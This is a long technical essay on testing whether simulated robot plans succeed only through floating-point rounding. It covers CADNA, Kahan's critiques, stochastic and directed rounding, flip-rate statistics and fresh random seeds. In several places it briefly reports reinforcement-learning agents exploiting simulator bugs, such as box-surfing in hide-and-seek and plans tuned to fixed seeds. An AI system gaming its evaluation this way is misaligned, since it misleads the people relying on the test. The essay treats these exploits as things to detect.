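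Treating a difference that is only rounding noise as zero gives the right answer when the exact difference is zero. The equation 0.3x² − 2.1x + 3.675 = 0 has a double root at 3.5 because its discriminant is exactly zero. In Jézéquel and Chesneaux's binary32 test, ordinary arithmetic made the discriminant slightly negative and reported two complex roots. CADNA classed it as a computational zero and found the double root. But this treatment can give the wrong answer when a real difference is smaller than the noise. In Bao and Zhang's hit-or-miss program, if the noise is larger than the tiny margin between z and the threshold, CADNA treats the two as equal and a "greater than" test gives the wrong answer, although with a warning.

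CADNA can also change how many iterations a loop runs. Jézéquel and Chesneaux used Newton's method to find a root, stopping when two successive guesses differed by less than 10⁻¹². The ordinary program stopped after 30 iterations, but under CADNA the same loop ran for 101 and logged 72 unstable branchings, probably because a difference that was pure noise no longer counted as "less than" the tolerance. CADNA may likewise make a contact solver do more iterations than it did in the nominal run. A programmer can avoid this by stopping when successive guesses are stochastically equal. Jézéquel did so with an iterative solver for 20 linear equations, which then took 29 iterations instead of the 1,000 it had taken with an ordinary tolerance of 10⁻⁴.

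### What the warnings check

The digit formula rests on an approximation. Suppose two computed numbers are x + a and y + b, where a and b are their accumulated rounding errors. Their product is

(x + a)(y + b) = xy + ay + bx + ab.

CADNA's theory keeps the terms that contain a single rounding error and drops products of errors, which are normally negligible. The computed result is then the exact answer plus a weighted sum of the individual rounding errors. If those errors are independent and average zero, the mean of the randomly rounded copies estimates the exact answer, and their results roughly follow a bell curve.

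The approximation can fail if x and y are both noise, because ab may then be as large as the other terms. Dividing by noise is also unsafe. CADNA therefore has to check, at each multiplication and division, whether the operands still have any correct digits. This check needs all three copies at the same point in the program, so Jézéquel and Chesneaux's version runs them in lockstep. If one copy took a different branch, there would no longer be three values of the same variable to compare.

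CADNA can log seven kinds of instability:

| Warning | What triggers it | Does it put the digit counts in doubt? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | both factors are noise | yes |
| Division | the divisor is noise | yes |
| Power | the base or the exponent is noise | yes |
| Branching | the difference between two compared numbers is noise | no |
| Mathematical function | the argument of a logarithm, exponential or square root is noise | no |
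| Intrinsic function | copies convert to different integers, or an absolute value, sign or remainder depends on noise | no |
| Cancellation | an addition or subtraction loses more than four digits (the default limit) | no |

In the first three cases, CADNA prints a critical warning that it cannot guarantee the results. In Muller's recurrence, a standard hard case for numerical software, CADNA prints up to eleven digits of a wrong limit, and only the warnings indicate a problem.

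Unstable branches do not trigger CADNA's critical warning. This makes sense for a tool that estimates how many digits are reliable, since the estimate still describes the path that the copies took. But it is the wrong priority for testing a plan, because a single unstable branch may decide whether the plan succeeds. CADNA can print the final position to ten digits and report that branch only as part of a count at the end.

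### Kahan's linear system

William Kahan, the main architect of IEEE 754, has long objected to this use of statistics. In *How Futile are Mindless Assessments of Roundoff in Floating-Point Computation?* (2006), he points out that the bell curve requires many independent errors of similar size. Often only one or two rounding errors cause nearly all of the error in the result, even in a calculation with millions of operations. Three samples can then easily have the same large error.

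His example is a pair of equations:

Ax + By = 0
Bx + Cy = 3

with A = 4,194,304, B = 4,194,303 and C = 4,194,302. The exact solution is x = 12,582,909 and y = −12,582,912. To find y, a program can eliminate x and then divide 3 by C − B·(B/A). That divisor is only about −0.00000024, although it is the difference between two numbers of about 4.2 million, so a tiny error in B·(B/A) has a large effect. According to Kahan, the only rounding errors that matter are in the division B/A and the multiplication by B. Each can go one of two ways. The chance that three independent samples agree on the first is 1/4, and the chance that they agree on both is 1/16.

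Kahan entered the system three times, under different variable names, into ProSolveur, a 1987 equation solver that used three randomly rounded computations. Twice, ProSolveur displayed x to only two digits, which was about right. The third time it displayed 12,509,611, implying an error below 0.00001 per cent. The true error was roughly 0.6 per cent, about 57,000 times larger. Kahan says that if the errors had followed a bell curve, the probability of such a miss would have been below 10⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰.

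Those coefficients need not cause a problem for CADNA in binary64. Since A is 2²², B/A is exactly 1 − 2⁻²², and multiplying it by B gives a number that fits in 44 bits. Neither step rounds, and CADNA does not perturb exact results. ProSolveur presumably perturbed exact results too, or did the elimination some other way. CADNA's rule for the third copy also seems to prevent the problem, because the second and third copies can never round the same operation in the same direction.

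Copies can round differently and still reach the same wrong number. An example is a smaller system of the same form in four-digit decimal arithmetic, with A = 99, B = 98 and C = 97, so that the exact value of y is −297.

| 98/99 | Multiplied by 98 | 97 minus the product | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| down to 0.9898 | down to 97.00 | 0 | undefined |
| down to 0.9898 | up to 97.01 | −0.01 | −300 |
| up to 0.9899 | down to 97.01 | −0.01 | −300 |
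| up to 0.9899 | up to 97.02 | −0.02 | −150 |

The second and third copies both give −300 when one rounds down and then up while the other rounds up and then down, which happens half the time. The first copy also gives −300 with probability 1/2, so all three agree on −300 in a quarter of runs. In those runs there is no warning, and the digit formula does not detect that the answer is 1 per cent out. Three fully independent copies would have agreed less often, in 5 runs out of 32.

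In the other three quarters of runs, the divisor is a computational zero and CADNA logs an unstable division. Rerunning the program with a different random seed would therefore probably expose the problem. The user has to change the seed, because CADNA uses the same one every time by default. With five different seeds, the chance of missing this error would fall to about 1 in 1,000.

### The dispute over the assumptions

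Other critics attacked the assumptions directly. Denis and colleagues cite a 1988 paper by Françoise Chatelin, which argues that under conditions often met in practice, confidence in a CESTAC estimate cannot exceed 5 per cent, although users expect 95 per cent. Parker objected that real rounding errors often fail to be independent, uniformly spread and zero on average, and proposed Monte Carlo arithmetic as a remedy. Kahan also gave an example of this problem, comparing two algebraically equal formulas at 300 very closely spaced inputs. When Denis and colleagues repeated the exercise, the differences formed regular stripes in both ordinary arithmetic and CADNA, but showed no pattern in Monte Carlo arithmetic.

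Jean-Marie Chesneaux and Jean Vignes replied in 1988 that the method gets the number of correct digits right with 95 per cent probability even when its assumptions fail. Jézéquel makes the more modest claim that the estimate stays correct to within one digit if the errors do not quite average zero. CADNA's defenders can also argue that the criticism was fair to the original CESTAC method but that CADNA answers it. CESTAC ran the program several times from start to finish and could not detect when a run had multiplied or divided by a number with no correct digits. CADNA carries out the runs in lockstep, so it can check its assumptions at every operation.

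Running the samples in lockstep answers part of the criticism, because it allows CADNA to catch failures of the first-order approximation that separate runs would miss unless someone inspected the intermediate values. But the checks detect only operations on noise. They do not test whether errors are independent, whether one or two dominate, or whether they average to zero. In the four-digit example, the critical operation can pass these checks. Sohier and colleagues likewise credit CADNA's checks with detecting only some violations of its model.

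Denis and colleagues found a case where CADNA fails to detect a large error. A binary64 counter starts at −5 × 10¹³. The program alternately adds a million and subtracts a millionth, 100 million times in total, so in exact arithmetic the counter ends at −50. CADNA gave about −103,000, reported three correct digits and logged no instability. The error comes from CADNA's random rounding, which goes up or down with equal probability. Near 5 × 10¹³, neighbouring binary64 numbers are 0.0078 apart, so a copy that should move down by a millionth moves down by 0.0078 half of the time. The average move is thousands of times too large, and all three copies drift together. Under Monte Carlo arithmetic, 1,000 runs had a mean of −45 and a standard deviation of 44, which correctly shows that no digit is reliable.

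An error from −50 to −103,000 is well outside Jézéquel's one-digit allowance. The binary32 clock would mislead CADNA in the same way.

CADNA is still useful for ordinary numerical work, where many errors of mixed sign are common and an estimate within a digit is good enough. In *Floating-point autotuning with customized precisions*, Chen, Jézéquel and Hilaire (2026) use it to obtain reference results when deciding which variables in a program can safely use fewer bits. They prefer it to a plain binary64 run, which has its own rounding errors and gives no indication of them.

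### What lockstep hides from an outcome test

CADNA makes all three copies of a computation take the same branch at each comparison. A success test is a comparison, so each run produces a single outcome, however much the copies disagree. If a robot's final distance from its goal differs from the permitted distance by less than the rounding error, CADNA logs an unstable branch at the line containing the success test. Unstable branches earlier in the rollout are harder to assess, because the run doesn't show where the other branch would have led.

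For example, CADNA's three copies of the dropped tennis racket would all have landed on the same edge or corner and bounced the same way. Their final positions could have agreed to many digits, even though separate runs ended in visibly different poses. That agreement would only mean that rounding had little effect after that bounce.

Boussu, Kosmatov and Védrine (2024), in *A Case Study on Numerical Analysis of a Path Computation Algorithm*, found this problem in a real planner from the company Thales. The planner looks for the lowest-cost route across a grid of 200 × 200 points with obstacles. The ordinary run produced a route of 320 points with a cost of 0.393257, while CADNA produced one of 322 points with a cost of about 0.392 and an estimated relative error of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵. The two costs differ by about 0.001, roughly a trillion times that error. CADNA printed a critical warning and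 counted 482,538 unstable branchings, but its error estimate covered only the one route that all its copies were forced to follow.

The same researchers then used Verrou, which perturbs the rounding in separate runs and lets each take its own branches. Ten runs gave routes of 300 to 324 points, and their costs had a standard deviation of 0.00027. This is a far more realistic estimate of how much the planner's answer can vary, although the ordinary run's cost was still about four standard deviations from the mean.

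Forcing a copy down a branch can also create errors that no real run would have. Denis and colleagues tested a program that checks the sign of a number b before taking a square root, and uses −b if b is negative. The exact value of b is zero, but its three copies were −0, 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ and −2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. CADNA treated b ≥ 0 as true for all three, so the third copy took the square root of a negative number, which is undefined. The program's result was exactly 10 in ordinary arithmetic, but CADNA reported that it had no correct digits. Separate runs with Monte Carlo arithmetic avoided the problem and gave about nine correct digits.

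An unstable branch does not necessarily affect the outcome. One in the Thales planner divides 0.5 by 0.005 and drops the fraction to get a grid index. Floating-point arithmetic gives 100, but the stored value of 0.005 is slightly too large, so dividing by it at much higher precision gives just under 100 and the index becomes 99. Boussu and colleagues followed both branches with another tool and found that they led to the same route. CADNA's count of unstable branches includes harmless ones like this as well as any that would change the route.

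A CADNA run is most useful for checking a plan when it reports no unstable branches and no critical warning. The sampled roundings then left no comparison in doubt, so the outcome probably doesn't depend on rounding, unless the copies share a bias, as they did in the counter. Rollouts with many contacts will rarely give this result. When they don't, CADNA's companion tool CADTRACE can list the lines responsible, and a tester can see whether they belong to the success test, the contact solver or something irrelevant to the plan. The tester needs separate runs to find out whether those branches change the outcome.

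## From repeated runs to a verdict on a plan

When each randomly rounded run can take its own branches, different runs can produce different outcomes. The tester must decide how many runs are enough and what it means if some disagree with the nominal run. The statistics are standard, but they come from numerical analysis, medicine and control engineering, so most of what follows about plans is an inference from those fields.

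### How many runs are enough

A random run flips if its outcome differs from that of the nominal run, and the flip rate f is the probability of a flip. Each run agrees with the nominal run with probability 1 − f, so if n runs use independent random numbers, all of them agree with it with probability (1 − f)^n. This is the chance that the test misses the problem. For a flip rate of 0.1 and three runs, it is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

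To keep that chance at or below α, the tester needs (1 − f)^n ≤ α. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − f), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − f).

For 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05.

| Flip rate | Runs needed | Chance that three runs miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.73 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 0.97 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 0.997 |

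Sohier and colleagues use the same formula to decide how many runs a digit count needs. They also point out a shortcut from clinical trials called the rule of three. If n runs produce no flip, the flip rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

The 95 per cent describes the test and not any particular plan. If a tester gives 59 runs to each of many plans with flip rates of 0.05 or more, at most about 5 per cent of those plans will pass. But if nearly all the plans tested have flip rates that high, most of those that pass may have them too, so the test doesn't guarantee that 95 per cent of passing plans have lower rates.

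If k of the n runs flip, a formula that Sohier and colleagues give for success rates puts the flip rate, with 95 per cent confidence, below

(k + 2)/(n + 4) + 1.65 · √((k + 2)(n − k + 2)/(n + 4)³).

Ten flips in 100 runs give a limit of about 0.17. When there are no flips, the rule of three gives a tighter limit.

Measuring a flip rate takes far more runs than showing that it is small. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues, 2014) checks policies by simulating each one many times. The bound it uses requires 26,492 runs to estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence. But 459 runs without a flip are enough to show, with the same confidence, that the flip rate is below 0.01.

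They also use Abraham Wald's sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the tester wants to accept plans with flip rates of 0.01 or less, reject those with 0.05 or more, and make either mistake at most about 5 per cent of the time. The test keeps a running ratio that starts at 1. Each agreement multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, and each flip multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5. The plan fails if the ratio reaches 19 and passes if it falls to 1/19. A plan that flips in its first two runs fails at once, because the ratio is then 25. A plan with no flips passes after 72 runs, and one with a single flip usually passes after 112.

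### Digits and outcomes

Tools for random rounding usually report how many digits of a result are reliable. Sohier and colleagues define reliability more carefully than Parker's estimate does. Let X be the result of a random run, x a reference value, and Z = X/x − 1 the relative error. Bit k is significant with probability p if |Z| ≤ 2^−k with at least that probability. They call a later bit contributing if it tends to bring the result closer to the reference, in which case it may still be worth keeping. In Kahan's sensitive pair of equations, the first 27 bits were significant with 99 per cent probability. Bits up to about the 32nd had at least a 51 per cent chance of contributing, and those after the 33rd were noise.

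Contributing bits are worth saving in a file, but they help little in a success test. Comparing a result with a threshold is safe only if the total error is smaller than the margin between them, and only significant bits bound that error.

If Z follows a bell curve centred on zero, the number of significant bits is −log₂ σ minus a correction. The usual correction for 99 per cent probability, 1.4 bits, is enough with 10,000 runs. At 95 per cent confidence, it rises to 1.8 bits with 30 runs and 4.0 bits with three. By the same calculation, CADNA's estimate from three copies holds with a probability of only 31 per cent when read as a count of significant bits at 95 per cent confidence. Discarding one more decimal digit, as Sohier and colleagues recommend, raises this probability above 99 per cent.

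The other method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Each run either agrees with the reference to k bits or does not, so it is a Bernoulli trial, a yes-or-no experiment with a fixed probability. The tester chooses n from the formula above and finds the largest k for which every run agrees. For Kahan's equations, 299 runs gave 26 bits, one fewer than the bell-curve method.

Sohier and colleagues tested both methods on a simulation of a column that buckles as a plate presses down on it. They ran the simulation in Europlexus, which engineers use to simulate explosions and reactor accidents. They used 30 noisy runs to predict how much the heights of points along the column would vary in another 70. The heights did not follow a bell curve, and the bell-curve method predicted too little variation. The Bernoulli method allowed for about 10 per cent of runs to fall outside its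 range, and at the worst point only 3 of the 70 did.

Rollouts with collisions are likely to cause the same difficulty. Suppose a robot has to drop a block within 2 cm of a target, and in 30 random runs the block lands 1.2 cm away on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01 cm. If the distances followed a normal distribution, the 2 cm limit would be 80 standard deviations above the mean, and failure would be practically impossible. But if the block catches on an edge and tumbles in one run out of 100, there is a 74 per cent chance that this happens in none of the 30 runs. The success test already marks each rollout as a success or a failure, so the tester can count outcomes directly without assuming how the landing positions are distributed.

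Distribution-free tests need more runs than tests that assume a bell curve. Chatelain, Tetrel and colleagues (2023), in *A numerical variability approach to results stability tests*, compared the ordinary output of fMRIPrep, a program that prepares brain scans for analysis, with 30 randomly rounded runs. They assumed the values followed a bell curve because a distribution-free test would have taken more than 100 runs for each person scanned. When they blurred the images only lightly, the test rejected the program's ordinary output. It accepted this output for everyone only when they blurred the images with a 15 mm filter, about twice the usual maximum. The heavier blurring helped partly because it makes the values follow a bell curve more closely.

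Their test also had to allow for about a million comparisons, one for each point in the image, because at the usual 5 per cent level about 50,000 points would look abnormal by chance. A tester who searches every position and velocity in a rollout for anomalies has the same problem, but can avoid it by counting one outcome per run.

Stochastic runs of the clock give results close to one another but not to the nominal result. Sohier and colleagues recommend using the nominal result as a reference to catch gaps like this. It is also the natural reference when testing a plan, because the test is meant to check the nominal success.

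### Agreement, mixtures and lone successes

Suppose the nominal run succeeded. If nearly all the random runs also succeed, the test gives no sign that rounding decides the outcome, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on how often it could. If many succeed and many fail, the plan is marginal. If almost none succeed, the result is what we would expect from a plan that exploits the simulator's usual way of rounding.

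The stopped clock can produce all of these results. It starts at 32,768 s and the deadline is 32,850 s, so a plan has 82 s to finish. Every plan succeeds in the nominal run because the clock never moves.

| Time the plan needs | Exact arithmetic | Flip rate under stochastic rounding | Typical flips in 59 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | success | practically 0 | 0 |
| 81.7 s | success | 0.27 | 16 |
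| 82.3 s | failure | 0.73 | 43 |
| 100 s | failure | practically 1 | 59 |

In exact arithmetic, the plan that needs 81.7 s meets the deadline and the one that needs 82.3 s misses it, but both give a mixture of outcomes. In cases this close, random rounding shows that the plan has no margin, but doesn't reliably show whether it meets the deadline. Flip rates between 0.05 and 0.95 occur only for plans that finish within about 0.8 s of the deadline. Any slower plan gives a lone success, however far it misses the deadline.

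The CESTAC rule's false alarm on the 60-second plan also looks like a lone success. A tester who gets a lone success from a CESTAC tool should therefore repeat the test with stochastic rounding before concluding that the plan is at fault.

A lone success could also be luck. If s is the success rate under random rounding, and the nominal run is a typical draw, the chance of one nominal success followed by n failures is s(1 − s)^n. For any s, this is at most 0.11 when n = 3 and 0.006 when n = 59. So if the tester picked the plan without looking at its nominal outcome, a few dozen failures make luck an unlikely explanation for the success.

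Plans from a search are different because the search keeps them for succeeding in the nominal run. If it tries 10,000 plans that each succeed under one rounding in 100, about 100 of them will pass the nominal run by luck, and almost all their random runs will fail. These plans are as unreliable as the one that exploits the stopped clock, but they can simply be discarded, whereas slow plans will keep passing until someone repairs the simulator's clock.

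Some random runs may crash instead of failing the success test. A crashed rollout should count as a flip, but the tester needs to find out why it crashed before rejecting the plan. Sohier and colleagues describe a test case on vibrating steam-generator tubes from code_aster, which the French electricity company EDF uses to simulate structures. The test passed on some computers and failed on others, and some randomly rounded runs stopped without a result. One cause was a formula that divided by the difference of two logarithms unless two numbers were exactly equal. After EDF's engineers corrected this and improved the accuracy of a sum, the two quantities studied differed from the original program's ordinary results by less than one part in a million, so those results had been nearly right despite the instability.

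### Marginal plans and perturbed starting states

A plan can be marginal without exploiting anything. The buckling column gives the same result in every ordinary run. When Sohier and colleagues ran it 100 times with Monte Carlo arithmetic, using noise somewhat larger than binary64 rounding, the direction it buckled depended on the noise. A plan that needs the column to buckle to the left could therefore succeed in every ordinary run and fail in many of the noisy ones. But a real column would be unpredictable too, because the direction is physically unstable. When the researchers moved one point of the column slightly sideways, the column buckled the same way in every noisy run, and 51 bits of its position were significant with 90 per cent probability.

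To tell physical sensitivity from a rounding problem, the tester needs a second set of rollouts that use ordinary rounding but start from slightly different states. The differences can range from a few ulps in the starting positions to the accuracy with which the real task can be set up. If these runs scatter as much as the randomly rounded ones, the task is sensitive to any small disturbance, as it would be if the motion were chaotic.

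| Random rounding, original start | Ordinary rounding, perturbed starts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| mixture | mixture | the task is sensitive to any small disturbance |
| mixture | nearly all succeed | something that rounding affects, such as the clock, is close to a limit |
| nearly all fail | nearly all succeed | ordinary rounding regularly favours the plan |
| nearly all fail | nearly all fail | the nominal success was luck |

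The 100-second plan belongs in the third row. Moving the robot's starting position by a tenth of a millimetre does not restart the clock, so the plan still succeeds from every start with ordinary rounding. Code that relies on rounding to nearest, or the bias of the CESTAC rule, can produce the same result, so a plan in this row needs a closer look before anyone calls it an exploit.

These readings are inferences, but researchers have made similar comparisons elsewhere. Chatelain and colleagues repeated their brain-scan analysis with different random seeds (the numbers that start a random-number generator), which changed the starting points of the program's optimisation routines. The results varied about as much as they did under random rounding, though the researchers warn that this need not hold for other programs. In *Comparing Perturbation Models for Evaluating Stability of Neuroimaging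 Pipelines* (2019), Kiar, de Oliveira Castro and colleagues compared Monte Carlo arithmetic to added noise and to changes of operating system.

Robotics researchers already use perturbed rollouts to choose policies. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some policies for putting a peg in a hole learned to drop the peg above the hole and catch it again at a better angle. The trick worked in simulation but needed precise timing and tended to fail on real robots, so the researchers trained several policies, added noise to their actions and chose the one that succeeded most often. Success under noise correlated well with success on the real robot. The trick probably had nothing to do with rounding, but if its timing were tight enough, random rounding might also change whether it succeeded, and rejecting it would still be the right decision.

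A policy also has to work from many starting states, and its flip rate may vary widely between them. In the brain-scan study, the average number of significant bits ranged from 2.5 to 8.5, depending on the person scanned and the amount of smoothing. Running 59 random rollouts from one start bounds the flip rate only for that start. One nominal and one random rollout from each of 59 randomly chosen starts would bound the average flip rate, but could easily miss a few starts where the policy always flips.

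### Choosing among many plans

A plan with a flip rate of 0.01 passes 59 runs with probability 0.99^59, or about 0.55. That may be acceptable for a single plan, since the plan succeeds under 99 roundings in 100. But a search may submit thousands or millions of plans, and then some with much higher flip rates will also pass.

| Flip rate | Chance of passing 59 runs | Expected passes among a million such plans |
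|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 553,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 48,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 2,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.000002 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0 |

Plans that exploit the stopped clock have flip rates close to 1, so the test removes them however many the search produces. The unsound plans that pass are the moderately fragile ones. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a search finds 1,000 plans with flip rates of 0.05 and 20 that never flip. After 59 runs of each plan, about 48 of the fragile plans remain, along with the 20 sound ones, so a plan chosen from those that passed is more likely to be fragile than sound.

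More runs solve this problem fairly cheaply. D'Argenio and colleagues, who call their policies schedulers, note that the risk of error accumulates when someone tests many of them. To keep the overall risk at α for M candidates, they lower the limit for each one to

α_M = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/M).

Putting this into the formula for n with a flip rate of 0.05 gives 59 runs for one plan, 193 runs each for a thousand plans and 328 runs each for a million. The number of runs per plan grows only with the logarithm of the number of plans. Growth is also logarithmic when the goal is to measure success rates, but even a single plan then needs far more runs. The formula in *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) gives about 61,000 runs each for a thousand policies, for estimates within 0.01 at 99 per cent confidence.

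Retesting a rejected plan with new random numbers removes the protection. A plan with a flip rate of 0.05 has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing each set of 59 runs, so someone who keeps retesting it will get a pass after about 20 attempts on average. The verdict has to be based on the combined results of all the attempts.

### Why the seeds must be fresh

These calculations assume that the plan was fixed before the random roundings were drawn. A random-number generator produces the same numbers each time it starts from the same seed, so 59 fixed seeds amount to 59 deterministic simulators. A search that can run its plans in all of them can look for plans that suit those particular roundings. Among a million plans with flip rates of 0.2, about two would pass on all 59 seeds, and those two would still flip in a fifth of their runs with new seeds.

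No published experiment appears to have tried this with rounding seeds, but the same effect is familiar in robotics. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, consider training a policy on n simulators with randomly chosen masses, friction and other properties. They call the resulting exaggeration the simulation optimisation bias:

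E[max over policies of the average score on the n simulators] − max over policies of the expected score.

This bias can't be negative, because the optimiser chooses the policy that best suits the n simulators, including their accidental features. The bias tends to shrink as n grows. By analogy, an optimiser that uses random rounding during training will probably produce sturdier plans, but its score on the training seeds will still be too high.

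*On Repetitive Scenario Design* (Calafiore, 2016) gives a limit on how much this kind of tuning can weaken a test. Suppose an engineer adjusts d numbers so that a design works in all of N sampled conditions. The chance that it fails in more than a fraction f of new conditions is at most the chance of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability f. With one adjustable number, this is (1 − f)^N, the formula for a fixed plan. With ten, showing at 95 per cent confidence that the design fails in no more than 5 per cent of new conditions takes 311 sampled conditions instead of 59. The theorem applies only to convex problems, where any local optimum is also a global one, so it does not cover neural networks. If it did, a policy with a million weights would need about 20 million conditions for the same guarantee.

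His solution is to tune the design on a smaller sample and then check it on a fresh one, repeating both steps if the check fails. In one example, with 2,000 conditions for tuning and 63,000 for checking, this took 224 seconds on average. The one-step method required tuning on 10,440 conditions, which took 2,790 seconds. The 63,000 checks took about three seconds because checking a finished design is much easier than finding one.

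In a rounding test, the seeds should be drawn after the plan is final and kept from the optimiser. The individual results should also be kept out of later training, since the optimiser can adapt to them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this kind of adaptation in a simulated game of hide-and-seek by Baker and colleagues. After the researchers fixed a bug that had let the hiders run away forever, the agents found further bugs during training, and the seekers ended up surfing on boxes to get around the hiders' forts.

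Rerunning a plan with fresh seeds corrects only for lucky roundings. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) study the use of statistical models to choose and score policies. In an artificial refugee-placement problem where no policy could do better than random assignment, a standard method still reported employment gains of about 60 per cent. They also prove that scoring the policy with a second model, trained on separate data, may not remove the exaggeration, because both models can have the same bias. Random runs of one simulator likewise share its equations, its time step and any bias in its rounding scheme. A plan that succeeds because of one of these can pass any number of runs with fresh seeds.

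## Re-running with directed rounding and at higher precision

Random rounding takes dozens of runs to give a firm result for one plan, and it can still miss a bias that all the runs share. A tester can instead repeat the rollout a few times without randomness, either rounding every operation in the same direction or computing with more digits. Most of what follows about plans is inferred from work on other programs.

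### Kahan's five schemes

In *How Futile are Mindless Assessments of Roundoff in Floating-Point Computation?*, William Kahan compares five ways of checking whether rounding has spoiled a result without mathematically analyzing the program. Lafage's three-digit calculation of a² − b², with a = 3.34 and b = 3.33, shows how these methods differ. The exact answer is 0.0667, but ordinary rounding gives 0.1.

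| Scheme | What the tester changes | Results for a² − b² |
|---|---|---|
| Higher precision | four, five, then six digits | 0.07, 0.067, 0.0667 |
| Directed rounding | everything down, then everything up | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Random rounding | each operation up or down at random | 0, 0.1 or 0.2 |
| Perturbed inputs | a or b, by 0.01 either way | 0, 0.1 or 0.2 |
| Interval arithmetic | a lower and an upper bound for every number | between 0 and 0.2 |

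Only higher precision gives the right answer here. Random rounding and perturbed inputs both show that the three-digit answer is unreliable, but the results from perturbed inputs would vary even in exact arithmetic, because changing a by 0.01 changes a² − b² by about 0.067. Interval arithmetic rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the exact answer must lie between the final bounds. Directed rounding does not reveal the error, because both squares shift in the same direction and the subtraction cancels the shift.

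Kahan thinks none of the schemes is foolproof and only two or three are worth trying. He considers higher precision very likely to work but resource-intensive. He thinks directed rounding is the most useful for the resources it takes, because it needs few and almost always reveals when a piece of code is too sensitive to rounding. He considers random rounding fatally flawed and warns that interval arithmetic is too often worthless when used naively. Some of his examples go wrong at so few inputs that all these schemes fail unless someone first breaks the program into smaller parts.

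The failure on a² − b² is a good reason to be cautious about directed rounding, but it involves only two rounding errors. The errors in a longer calculation are much less likely to cancel so closely.

### Rounding everything in one direction

Besides rounding to nearest, IEEE 754 requires modes that round every inexact result up, down or towards zero. On a system that gives access to these modes, the tester can switch the mode and run the same compiled program again. Directed rounding therefore tests the same code that produced the nominal outcome, whereas recompiling the program at another precision may also reorder its additions or fuse its operations.

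Kahan demonstrates the method on a series whose exact sum is 9,240. The program adds terms until they no longer change the total, and it keeps a running correction for the digits that each addition loses. As written, it gives 9240.000000000000. A compiler that optimizes too aggressively can treat the correction as algebraically zero and delete it, after which the program gives 9240.000001147523. Someone who did not know the exact sum might accept either number. When Kahan reran both versions, first rounding down and then rounding up, the results convinced him that the compiler had made the program much worse.

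Directed rounding also exposes the stopped binary32 clock. Rounding up adds 0.0039 s at each step instead of 0.001 s, so the clock runs almost four times too fast. It starts 82 s before the deadline and reaches it after 21 s of simulated motion.

| Time the plan needs | To nearest (nominal) | Down or towards zero | Up | Binary64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | success | success | success | success |
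| 60 s | success | success | failure | success |
| 100 s | success | success | failure | failure |

Directed rounding gives the same results for the 60-second plan, which is sound, and the 100-second plan, which is not. Disagreement between the rounding modes therefore shows that the outcome is sensitive to rounding, but not which outcome is right. Binary64 does distinguish the two plans, so it makes sense to find suspicious plans with directed rounding first, then judge them at higher precision.

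Directed rounding is a severe test for long rollouts, because its errors can all go in the same direction and so grow in proportion to the number of steps. Kahan recommends it for subprograms, and a tester could similarly save the simulator's state just before a collision and re-run only the next few steps. Testers also need to check a failure before attributing it to the plan, because Lamotte and colleagues found that some mathematical functions in the GNU library misbehave when the rounding direction changes.

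### Adding digits until the outcome settles

A re-run at higher precision can go as follows.

1. Record the starting state, the actions, the random numbers and the outcome of the nominal run. Replay them in binary32 to confirm that the recording reproduces the outcome.
2. Replay them in binary64.
3. Replay them with a library such as MPFR, which calculates with any chosen number of bits and rounds every result correctly. Reasonable choices would be 113, 200 and 400 bits.
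4. Stop when the outcome no longer changes and the measurement behind it has settled.

The measurement matters because an outcome has only two possible values. In a well-behaved program that uses p bits, the rounding error is about C × 2^−p, where C depends on how strongly the program amplifies errors. A run with many more bits has a far smaller error, so the difference between its result and the p-bit result is a good estimate of the p-bit run's error.

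Suppose a block has to land within 2 cm of a target. It lands 1.99997 cm away in binary32 and 2.000012 cm away in binary64. Raising the precision to 113 bits changes the binary64 distance by only 10⁻⁹ cm. The binary64 result misses the limit by about 10,000 times that change, so rounding is very unlikely to account for the failure. The nominal success in binary32 came from rounding.

If the measurement does not settle as precision increases, matching outcomes are weak evidence that the outcome does not depend on rounding. A long run with many collisions may amplify errors so much that its outcomes at different precisions are close to random, and with two equally likely outcomes, three independent runs would all agree a quarter of the time. A measurement that settles is not proof either, since a few programs converge on the same wrong answer at every precision anyone is likely to try.

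### Keeping the comparison fair

The re-run should use the same time step as the nominal run, because a shorter step reduces a different kind of error. It should also start from exactly the same numbers, which is easy to get wrong if the simulator saves its state as text. Kahan notes that a binary64 number can need up to 17 significant decimal digits for a program to read back the same value. Excel 2000 displayed at most 15, and he found 27 different numbers near 1 that it displayed as exactly 1.

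Constants need the same care. The binary32 number nearest to 0.001 is about 0.0010000000475. If the tester keeps that value as the clock's step in the re-run, every addition between 32,768 s and the deadline is exact at 53 bits or more, and the clock reaches the deadline on step 82,000 at every such precision. If the tester instead enters 0.001 again at each precision, the additions are inexact, and the result depends on which way they round.

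| Bits | Step on which the clock reaches the deadline |
|---|---|
| 53 | 82,001 |
| 113 | 82,000 |
| 120 | 82,001 |
| 200 | 82,000 |

A plan that finishes on step 82,001 could therefore succeed at 53 bits, fail at 113, succeed at 120 and fail at 200. Its outcome would depend on the precision no matter how many digits the tester added.

Reusing a random seed may not reproduce the same disturbances when a program is re-run at higher precision. A generator may use twice as many random bits for a binary64 number as for a binary32 one, so the two runs would receive different numbers from the same seed. Recording the numbers and reusing them avoids this.

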